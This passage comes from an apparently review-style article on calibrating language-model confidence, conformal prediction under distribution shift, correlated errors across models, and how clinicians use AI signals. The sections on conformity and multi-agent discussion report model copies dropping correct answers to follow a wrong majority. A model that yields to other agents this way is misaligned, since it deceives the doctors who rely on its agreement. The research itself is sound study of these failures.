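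Separate cutoffs can also appear to work better than they do. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) grouped intensive-care patients by whether their records contained a particular measurement, because hospitals differ in what they record. The study used conventional models that predict death in hospital, not language models. One dataset had 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and the other came from six care units of a single hospital. The study calibrated on some hospitals or units and tested on others.

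With one cutoff for everyone, coverage in the worse-covered of the two groups was on average 3 to 8 points away from the 90% target. Separate cutoffs reduced this gap for all three models on both datasets, by a median of 1.9 points. But when the team measured the gap within each test hospital of the larger dataset instead of pooling patients, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and for one the gap grew slightly. Pooling can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. If a group's coverage is 84% at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, its pooled coverage is 90%, even though both hospitals are 6 points off. Grouping patients by their predicted risk of death gave smaller gaps in the pooled data than grouping them by whether the measurement was missing, so the most obvious groups are not necessarily the best ones to calibrate on.

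### What changes in a new setting

A cutoff chosen at one hospital may fail at another because the patients are older or sicker, the doctors order different tests, or the notes are in another language. The patients are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. A cutoff may also fail at the hospital where it was chosen if the hospital changes the prompt or installs a new version of the model, because the same record may then get a different score from the one it had when the cutoff was chosen.

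A fitted temperature has the same problem. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowered the model's confidence to 58% on questions it got right 60% of the time. If the model produced the same log-scores on harder cases but got only 40% right, its confidence at that temperature would still be 58%. Shen's tests showed that the best temperature can change a great deal from one set of questions to another.

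Coverage can fall far below its target at a new hospital. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conventional models that predict chronic kidney disease. With a 90% target, coverage fell from 97% on the original data to between 22% and 25% on records from a different hospital database. Two of the models returned a single answer for nearly every patient, so a doctor would have seen a confident prediction that was usually wrong. The paper suggests treating a fall in coverage as a warning that the patients have changed. This is sensible, but the hospital can only measure the fall after it learns the true diagnoses.

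*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same. The researchers calibrated language models on questions that each model answered alone, then let the models read other models' answers before responding. When those answers were unanimously wrong, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. A hospital that lets several models discuss a case should therefore calibrate them on answers given after discussion.

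### Correcting for the change

If only the mix of patients has changed, reweighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. Suppose that half of the calibration cases are children and half are adults, and that the cutoff covers 82% of children and 98% of adults, or 90% on average. At a hospital where 90% of patients are children, it would cover only 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 98% = 83.6%. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case a weight equal to how much more common such patients are in the new setting:

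$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here each child has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each adult a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The method sorts the scores as before, but adds up the cases' weights instead of counting cases. It stops when the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes a weight for the new patient. The children's higher scores now count for more, so the cutoff rises and the lists get longer.

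Angelopoulos and Bates state two conditions for this guarantee. The weights must be correct, and patients with the same record must have the same chance of each disease in both settings, a situation known as covariate shift. An epidemic would violate the second condition because it would change how likely each disease is in a patient with a cough and a fever. The conformity experiment would violate it too, and reweighting questions cannot help there because the question is unchanged.

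Unequal weights also make the calibration sample less informative. The effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 100 cases, half of them children and half adults, this gives an effective number of 61. If a few cases have most of the weight, the effective number can be tiny, and coverage varies as much as it would with a sample of that size.

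Nobody can count how common a free-text record is, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the weights indirectly. They turn each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. Calibration prompts that are hard for the classifier to distinguish from new ones get high weights. If the two settings are very different, ordinary reweighting can give the new prompt so much weight that every answer goes on the list. They avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

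They tested the method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% target, each of the 16 older open models had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several were below 90% on more than half. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage, mostly by correcting the worst cases, and made the prediction sets only modestly larger. Reweighting needs no correct answers from the new setting, but it needs a batch of prompts from there. The proof also allows coverage to fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two settings, and a hospital cannot measure this without labelled cases.

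For gradual change, a hospital can give older cases less weight. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a bound on how much coverage can fall:

$$P(\text{correct answer in set}) \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{w}_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tilde{w}_i$ is the case's share of the total weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much the population has changed since that case, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If every $\varepsilon_i$ is 0.05, the bound drops from 90% to about 80%. The hospital never knows these values, so it must guess how quickly to reduce the weight of old cases. If each case has 1% less weight than the next newer one, the effective number of cases never exceeds about 200, however many records the hospital keeps.

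Another approach is to use a score that is less sensitive to the change. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal calculations at each layer to measure how much the question makes the model's answer more predictable, then averages this with the share of sampled responses that give the same answer. On questions from mismatched subjects, prediction sets from five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters missed the correct answer 11.9% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% for an existing method that uses only the models' outputs. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. The paper acknowledges that its score does not restore the coverage guarantee in a new setting. The score also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give their customers.

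Lin's and Wang's methods are most useful to a hospital with no labelled cases of its own. If it can label some, the simpler and safer choice is to refit the temperature and choose a new cutoff locally, because the hospital then doesn't have to estimate how its patients differ from those elsewhere. If it uses 199 cases to choose the cutoff and separate cases to refit the temperature, the chance that coverage is below 85% is only about 2%, as long as future patients resemble the local sample. The hospital would have to repeat this whenever it changed the prompt or the model, and keep checking coverage in case its patients changed.

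## Whether models that agree make the same mistakes

In the ideal case described earlier, three models with independent errors gave unanimous answers that were right 98.5% of the time. With real models, the value of a unanimous answer depends on how often the models are wrong on the same cases.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose again that three models answer yes-or-no questions and are each right 80% of the time. This time all three fail together on 10% of the questions, perhaps because the same false claim appears in much of the text they learned from. On the other 90%, their errors are independent. Each model must still have a total error rate of 20%, so its error rate $a$ on those other questions satisfies

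$$0.1 + 0.9a = 0.2$$

which gives $a = 1/9$, or about 11%. All three models are right on 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% of all questions and wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%. The chance that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

$$\frac{0.632}{0.632 + 0.101} = 0.86$$

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is right | Majority is right if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 73% | 86% | 98.5% |
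| 2 to 1 | 27% | 89% | 80% |

A split vote is now slightly more reliable than a unanimous one, because the models never split on questions where they all make the same mistake. The AUROC of unanimity falls from 0.75 to 0.48, so a hospital that referred split votes to a doctor would do no better than one that referred cases at random.

Adding more models would not help. Nine models with the same blind spot would still all fail on 10% of the questions, but they would all be right less often than a smaller group would. So their unanimous answers would be right only 76% of the time, while an eight-to-one vote would almost always be right. A majority vote could be right at most 90% of the time.

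This is an extreme case, since real questions don't divide neatly into those that every model gets wrong and those on which models err independently. In most tests, unanimous answers are more reliable than split ones, but much less reliable than they would be if the models' errors were independent.

### Effective votes

A common way to measure the overlap is the correlation $r$ between two models' errors, where an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If the errors of $n$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

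$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent errors, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of models. The number of independent models that would give the same variance is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

This is the number of effective votes, which equals $n$ if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the example above, any two models are both wrong on 11.1% of the questions, so $r$ is (0.111 − 0.2²)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.44, and the three models count as 1.6 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the number of effective votes above $1/r$, or 2.25.

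In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation that made the models' errors independent, but still let some pairs be harder than others, predicted about 94%.

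The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Unanimity therefore helped predict whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.65 by these figures. But about one in eleven unanimous answers was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the models' errors had been independent.

Some of these errors may not be real, because people disagreed about how to label many of the sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people chose the same label, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure for the full set to 1.94.

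### Choosing a second model

A second model from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first, even though companies train their models separately. In Kohli's test, models from the same company were on average only slightly more alike than models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

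Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on more of their errors. Even after allowing for company and design, more accurate models had more similar errors.

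This does not prove that the models learned the same misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which raises agreement above 33% even between models that have little in common. Some answer keys are also wrong, and on those questions two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. This could make accurate models in particular look alike, because these questions make up a larger share of their few "errors".

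More similar errors also don't mean more shared errors in total, because accurate models are wrong less often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models judge whether claims are true, and accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

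The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then share an error on 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%, or to 6.4% if the correlation also rises to 0.6. A hospital should therefore usually prefer a more accurate second model to one whose errors are only less correlated with the first model's.

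Their tests on 15 open models support this. They mostly read each model's judgement with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Judgements taken from the models' text overlapped more than those from probes, mainly because they were less accurate.

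A hospital could find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "the fracture is in the thigh bone" and also both accept "the fracture is not in the thigh bone", one of those claims must be false, so the models share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove errors for at least 2% to 11%. It misses models that are wrong without contradicting themselves, which are more dangerous.

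### How often every model fails

For three or more models, the correlation between the errors of each pair does not determine how often all the models get the same question wrong. The table shows two invented groups of three models that answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Every model gets 20 wrong, and any two models in the same group are both wrong on 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60 | 70 |
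| One wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective votes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 86% | 100% |

Group A's majority vote is more accurate, but Group B's unanimous answers are never wrong. Both groups have the same number of effective votes, so a doctor cannot use that number to judge how far to trust a unanimous answer.

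Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method that selects one of the models' answers, including a majority vote, could exceed 94.8% on these problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2%. These figures are rough because there were so few shared failures, but the gap between the predicted and observed rates grew with the number of models, as it would if the models shared a blind spot like the one in the first example.

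Models were more likely to all fail on the same question when it had no answer options. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least one of the 52 models with complete results got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model got the same ten wrong (12.7%). With options, at least one of several dozen models can find the right answer by luck or elimination. Multiple-choice exams may therefore understate how often every model would fail to name a patient's disease when given no options.

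Models that write free text can all be wrong in different ways, and the doctor would then have their disagreement as a warning. Chen's rates are therefore an upper limit on how often all the models could agree on the same wrong answer.

### Consistent errors across companies

Ding's student experiment produced 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, 48% of GPT-4.1's consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was more consistent on these questions than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, with average agreement of 89% compared with 82%, but no more accurate. Across all combinations of model, prompt and subject, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20 to 0.59.

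Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions.

| Claude model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Share with the same wrong option | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters. The difference from chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. On six questions, all four models were wrong, though the answer key may be wrong for at least one of them.

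GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions. The counts in the table imply that 34% to 45% of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong, and 21% to 27% of those it shared with Opus. Many errors therefore remained when a model from another company agreed, even on questions where both models had high confidence in the answer. The sample is very small, and the questions are hard enough that these rates would greatly overstate the error rate on routine cases.

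Some of the agreement may also have come from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini kept choosing the same answer text on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose D less often than the other letters, regardless of which answer was listed there. Sampling a question fifty times with its options in a fixed order cannot reveal these effects. A hospital that tests consensus on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options separately for each model.

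### What disagreement still catches

Shared errors limit the value of consensus but don't eliminate it. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement from other models can reveal errors that one model makes consistently. Using probes to read both models, Gorbett and colleagues found that a second model's disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. A doctor who reviewed the cases where the models disagreed could catch those errors, but would miss the other 60%, where the models agreed.

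Errors are also less correlated between different models than between repeated samples from one model. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of samples from the best single model, and 0.42 between the errors of six models of similar accuracy. By the formula for effective votes, three samples were equivalent to 1.2 independent votes and three models to 1.6. Voting among three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than voting among three samples. This advantage depends on the models being about equally good. When Chen formed every possible group of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote on the harder questions was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strong one.

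The risk that models will agree on a wrong answer also varies greatly with the questions. Farajiamiri and colleagues found only one radiology question in 169 on which at least 80% of their 34 models chose the same wrong answer. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answer on ten of 46 questions. Neither rate would apply to a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital would have to count the errors among unanimous answers to its own cases.

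### Votes after discussion

Some medical systems let several copies of a model discuss a case before they vote, like doctors at a case conference. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested what this does to the value of agreement. Their system worked in five steps:

1. A model names three medical specialties relevant to the question.
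2. Three copies of the model, each in the role of one specialist, analyse the question separately and vote.
3. Another copy summarises the three analyses in a short report.
4. Each specialist reads the report and votes again.
5. A final copy reads the revised positions and gives the system's answer.

The experiment used three open models on 1,272 English questions from the United States medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. The table gives the results for the English questions.

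| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before discussion | 81% | 90% | 56% |
| Unanimous after discussion | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers, before | 90% | 94% | 80% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers, after | 85% | 92% | 71% |
| AUROC of agreement, before | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of agreement, after | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Final answer right: unanimous throughout | 90% | 94% | 81% |
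| Final answer right: split 2 to 1, then unanimous | 59% | 63% | 58% |

On the Vietnamese questions, the AUROC fell from 0.62–0.65 to 0.54–0.56. Discussion made the specialists agree more often, but their agreement was then only a weak indicator of whether they were right.

The last two rows show why. Suppose three specialists are unanimous on 80 of 100 questions and right on 72 of them. On the other 20, the majority is right 12 times. A hospital could send those 20 to a doctor, who would find eight errors. If every dissenter then gives in to the majority, all 100 answers become unanimous and 84 are right. The system has made no new errors, but the hospital can no longer tell which 20 answers were doubtful.

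A discussion could avoid this if only mistaken dissenters changed their minds. In the experiment, a lone dissenter who was right adopted the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases, while dissenters who were wrong switched only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases. When the team used the recorded votes to simulate right and wrong dissenters switching at the same rate, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, as low as in the experiment. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, although the final votes were unanimous about equally often.

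The votes cast before discussion are a better guide to whether an answer is correct, because each specialist voted without seeing the others' answers. These votes are not fully independent, since the specialists are copies of one model. After discussion, all three have read the same report, so one persuasive mistake can account for several votes. Even among answers that were unanimous after discussion, the earlier votes helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67. When Qwen3-32B answered the 80% of English questions with the most agreement and deferred the rest, its error rate was 10.2% using the first votes to measure agreement and 15.5% using the final votes, compared with 16.7% when it answered every question.

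The final answers after discussion were about as accurate as a simple majority of the first votes. On the English questions, they were 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the most common answer among five ordinary samples from the same model. Agreement among those five samples also had a higher AUROC, 0.74 to 0.78, although the team drew them with more randomness, which may explain part of the difference.

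Councils of different models also agreed on wrong answers. On the Vietnamese questions, a council of all three models was unanimous 40% of the time before discussion, compared with 72% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. Its unanimous answers were more accurate, at 86.3% compared with 79.8%. This gap may overstate the benefit of mixing models, because a council that is unanimous less often may be unanimous mainly on easier questions. The AUROCs, which take every question into account, were closer, at 0.68 and 0.65. After discussion, the accuracy of the mixed council's unanimous answers fell to 73.5% and its AUROC fell to 0.57. Most of the added agreement came from the smallest model adopting the others' answers.

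Nguyen and colleagues tested only one round of discussion, using exam questions and compressed models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Stronger models might defend a correct minority view better. Until someone shows that they do, a system that uses discussion should record the models' first votes and use those votes to decide when to defer.

### When the models disagree with the experts

All these error rates depend on knowing the right answer, which is harder to establish for real patients than for exam questions. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient, and three language models graded the ten models' answers against it. The researchers had picked 161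 of the cases because the models disagreed with the diagnosis made on the ward.

The ten models tended to do well and badly on the same patients, and the correlation between two models' scores was typically about 0.59. OpenAI's models were the most alike. Claude 4.1 Opus was the least like the others, but it also had the lowest average score, so its disagreement would not have been a useful second opinion. These correlations are between graded scores, not errors, and some of the correlation may come from the graders or from mistakes in the reference diagnoses. If the models' errors did have a correlation of 0.59, the ten models would be worth 1.6 independent votes.

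The team checked for such mistakes by asking its most senior specialists to rediagnose the 20 patients on whom the models had disagreed most with the panels. When judged against the new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher on average than the original panels, though the difference was clear only for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The senior specialists had seen the models' diagnoses and could have been influenced by them, and 20 selected cases are weak evidence about the other 280. Even so, some of the errors that the ten models seemed to share were probably the experts' errors. If the same is true of other tests, those tests make models appear to fail together more often than they do. When a hospital's models all contradict a doctor's diagnosis, the hospital has good reason to review the case, even though the models may share a mistake.

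### When several answers are right

Relying on agreement can also make correct answers look doubtful. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 samples, a model recommends acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times, and both are correct. The self-consistency of acetaminophen is only 0.3, although 18 of the 20 answers are correct. If one model recommended acetaminophen and another recommended ibuprofen, they would appear to disagree, and a consensus system would send the question to a doctor unnecessarily.

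The team wrote 12,000 factual questions, none of them medical, with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 48% to 62%, while its average self-consistency fell from 51% to 36%. Its self-consistency fell nearly three times as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and alternates between them. When the test mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers, most confidence signals became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

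Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the different answers a model samples, instead of using only the most common one. This gave the best results on mixed questions and still worked on those with one correct answer. But the method could be risky for diagnosis, because a model whose answers are split between pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung might also get a high total, even though the patient has only one of them and the treatments differ.

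Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. Confidence obtained this way fell only from 79% to 76% as the number of correct answers rose from one to six, but it was generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In medicine, the problem is probably greatest for treatment, where several drugs may be acceptable. A hospital could avoid much of it by asking several models whether a specific drug is suitable for the patient, since that question has a single answer on which they can agree or disagree.

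## What clinicians do with probabilities, sets and agreement signals

A confidence signal helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to a better decision. Doctors can follow AI advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and researchers have found both errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

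The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* made the opposite error. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer only 139 times. In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched to a wrong answer 82 times. The net gain from the advice was only 57 right answers. Always following it would have produced a net gain of 815, and a signal that perfectly identified the good advice could have produced a gain of 1,384.

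### Probabilities

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The radiologists gave a probability for each of 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the average of five experts. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, so radiologists made about 5% fewer errors when they had the predictions.

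Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more. This makes sense, because a doctor who combines two opinions has to know how far to trust each, and an overconfident doctor may overrule good advice. But the evidence for this association is weak, since it was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured the radiologists' calibration with a ten-bin ECE instead. The experiment also did not vary the form of the AI's output, so it does not show whether another format would have helped more.

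Even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead a doctor who knows something the model does not. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibration holds only for the information the model has. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of heart failure based on the medical record, which is odds of 1 to 4. The doctor then hears a sound in the lungs that is three times as common in patients with heart failure as in those without it. If this sign is independent of the information in the record, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. With a treatment threshold of 25%, the doctor should treat the patient, although the model's 20% alone falls below the threshold.

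### A traffic light based on three models

A doctor can take in a colour faster than a set of probabilities. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in the use of AI to two groups. All the physicians judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

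The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the colours work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models state 100% confidence.

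For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% would average 75% and give a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 90% would give an orange one. The ratings are not calibrated, so if the models are overconfident, many wrong recommendations will get an orange light.

The group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so the gain does not mean 7.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred patients. It is still encouraging, because the doctors had already received at least ten hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output.

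The trial cannot show that consensus between models caused the improvement, because the doctors saw the benchmark accuracy and the traffic light together and no group saw just one. A reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have produced part of the gain, especially since half the recommendations were flawed. The light also depends on average confidence, which does not measure how much the models agree. To isolate the effect of consensus, a trial would have to compare a light based on three models with one based on a single model.

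The planted errors may also have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. Consensus fails when several models make the same mistake, and the three models may have detected the planted errors more easily than errors they would all have made themselves. The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI, so it does not show whether doctors with flawed advice and a warning do better than doctors with no advice.

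### Hiding doubtful answers

Researchers who estimate the benefit of deferral often assume that when an AI defers, doctors decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing to it, and chose treatments.

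The clinicians had no AI input for the first three patients. For the other six, a conventional model scored the three diseases using chest X-rays and other clinical data. One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the team had chosen to hide. The table shows the diagnosis results for only the predictions chosen for hiding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
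|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms, among patients without the disease | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the disease | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions nearly restored the clinicians' accuracy, but it changed the kind of error they made. Compared with no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% in relative terms and missed treatments by 35%, though only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. At these rates, if half of 100 patients had the disease, clinicians would raise three fewer false alarms but miss three or four more diagnoses than without AI. Overall accuracy does not show this change, which would leave patients worse off overall if missing the disease does more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

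Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to pass a comprehension check on it. Seeing scores for only some diseases may also have drawn attention away from the others. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and the team suggests this could have led them to think more slowly and make more mistakes.

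The experiment leaves some doubt about whether hiding the predictions caused the extra missed diagnoses. They were almost as common in the group that saw the wrong predictions, at 44%. Clinicians also always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have affected comparisons with those cases. The comparison between the two groups with AI is more reliable because the team assigned clinicians to them at random. There, hiding the predictions halved the false alarms and barely changed the number of missed diagnoses.

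A real system would also be worse than Jabbour's team at choosing which predictions to hide. The team picked the 28 hidden predictions by hand, knowing the right answers, and the model was right on only 10% of them. In the discussion experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B deferred the 20% of questions on which its first votes agreed least. The reported error rates imply that about 57% of the deferred answers were right. A hospital that used such a signal would often withhold good advice, and Jabbour's experiment does not measure how this would affect doctors.

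Results also differed by training. The wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but by only six among physicians. Hiding them recovered 15 and four points respectively. The study had too few participants to test these differences for significance.

### Prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on members of the public in three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. The lists did not show probabilities or rank the answers.

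People given conformal sets were more accurate than people always given three answers in all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. Their accuracy on the emotion task was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those given three answers. The conformal sets were shorter on average and helped most when they contained a single answer. In a further test with longer sets, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets made people clearly faster on only one of the three tasks.

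People given prediction sets would often have done better by copying the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task and was also more accurate than they were on names. The sets did not show which answer was the model's first choice, so people had to pick among the candidates themselves. They chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated coverage, but they did not necessarily choose an answer outside it when it lacked the correct one. On photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

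Sets also helped doctors in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 62 cardiologists interpreted recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested answer and the other received a set. The group with sets was more accurate, especially on complex cases, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average score with sets was higher than about 70% of the scores with single answers. For cardiologists with less than ten years' experience, d was 0.67. Adding a written explanation of the advice improved accuracy further.

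This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which people secretly control what looks to participants like a working system. It tests how doctors respond to sets, not how well a deployed system would choose them. A set is also more likely than a single answer to include the truth, so the cardiologists with sets may have benefited from better information as well as a better format. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both kinds of list the same coverage.

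Hullman and colleagues object that nobody can say how best to use a prediction set, because it does not indicate which of its answers is more likely. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient with chest pain has a 1/2 chance of a strained muscle, 1/3 of pneumonia and 1/6 of a blood clot in the lung. A system with 95% coverage returns a set containing pneumonia and a clot. The doctor would give a blood thinner if the chance of a clot were above 40%, but the set does not indicate whether it is.

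| What the doctor does with the set | Chance of a clot | Gives the blood thinner? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the set 95% and divides it in proportion to the earlier estimates | 32% | No |
| Treats both answers in the set as equally likely | 50% | Yes |
| Prepares for the worst answer in the set | Not used | Yes, if an untreated clot is the worst outcome |

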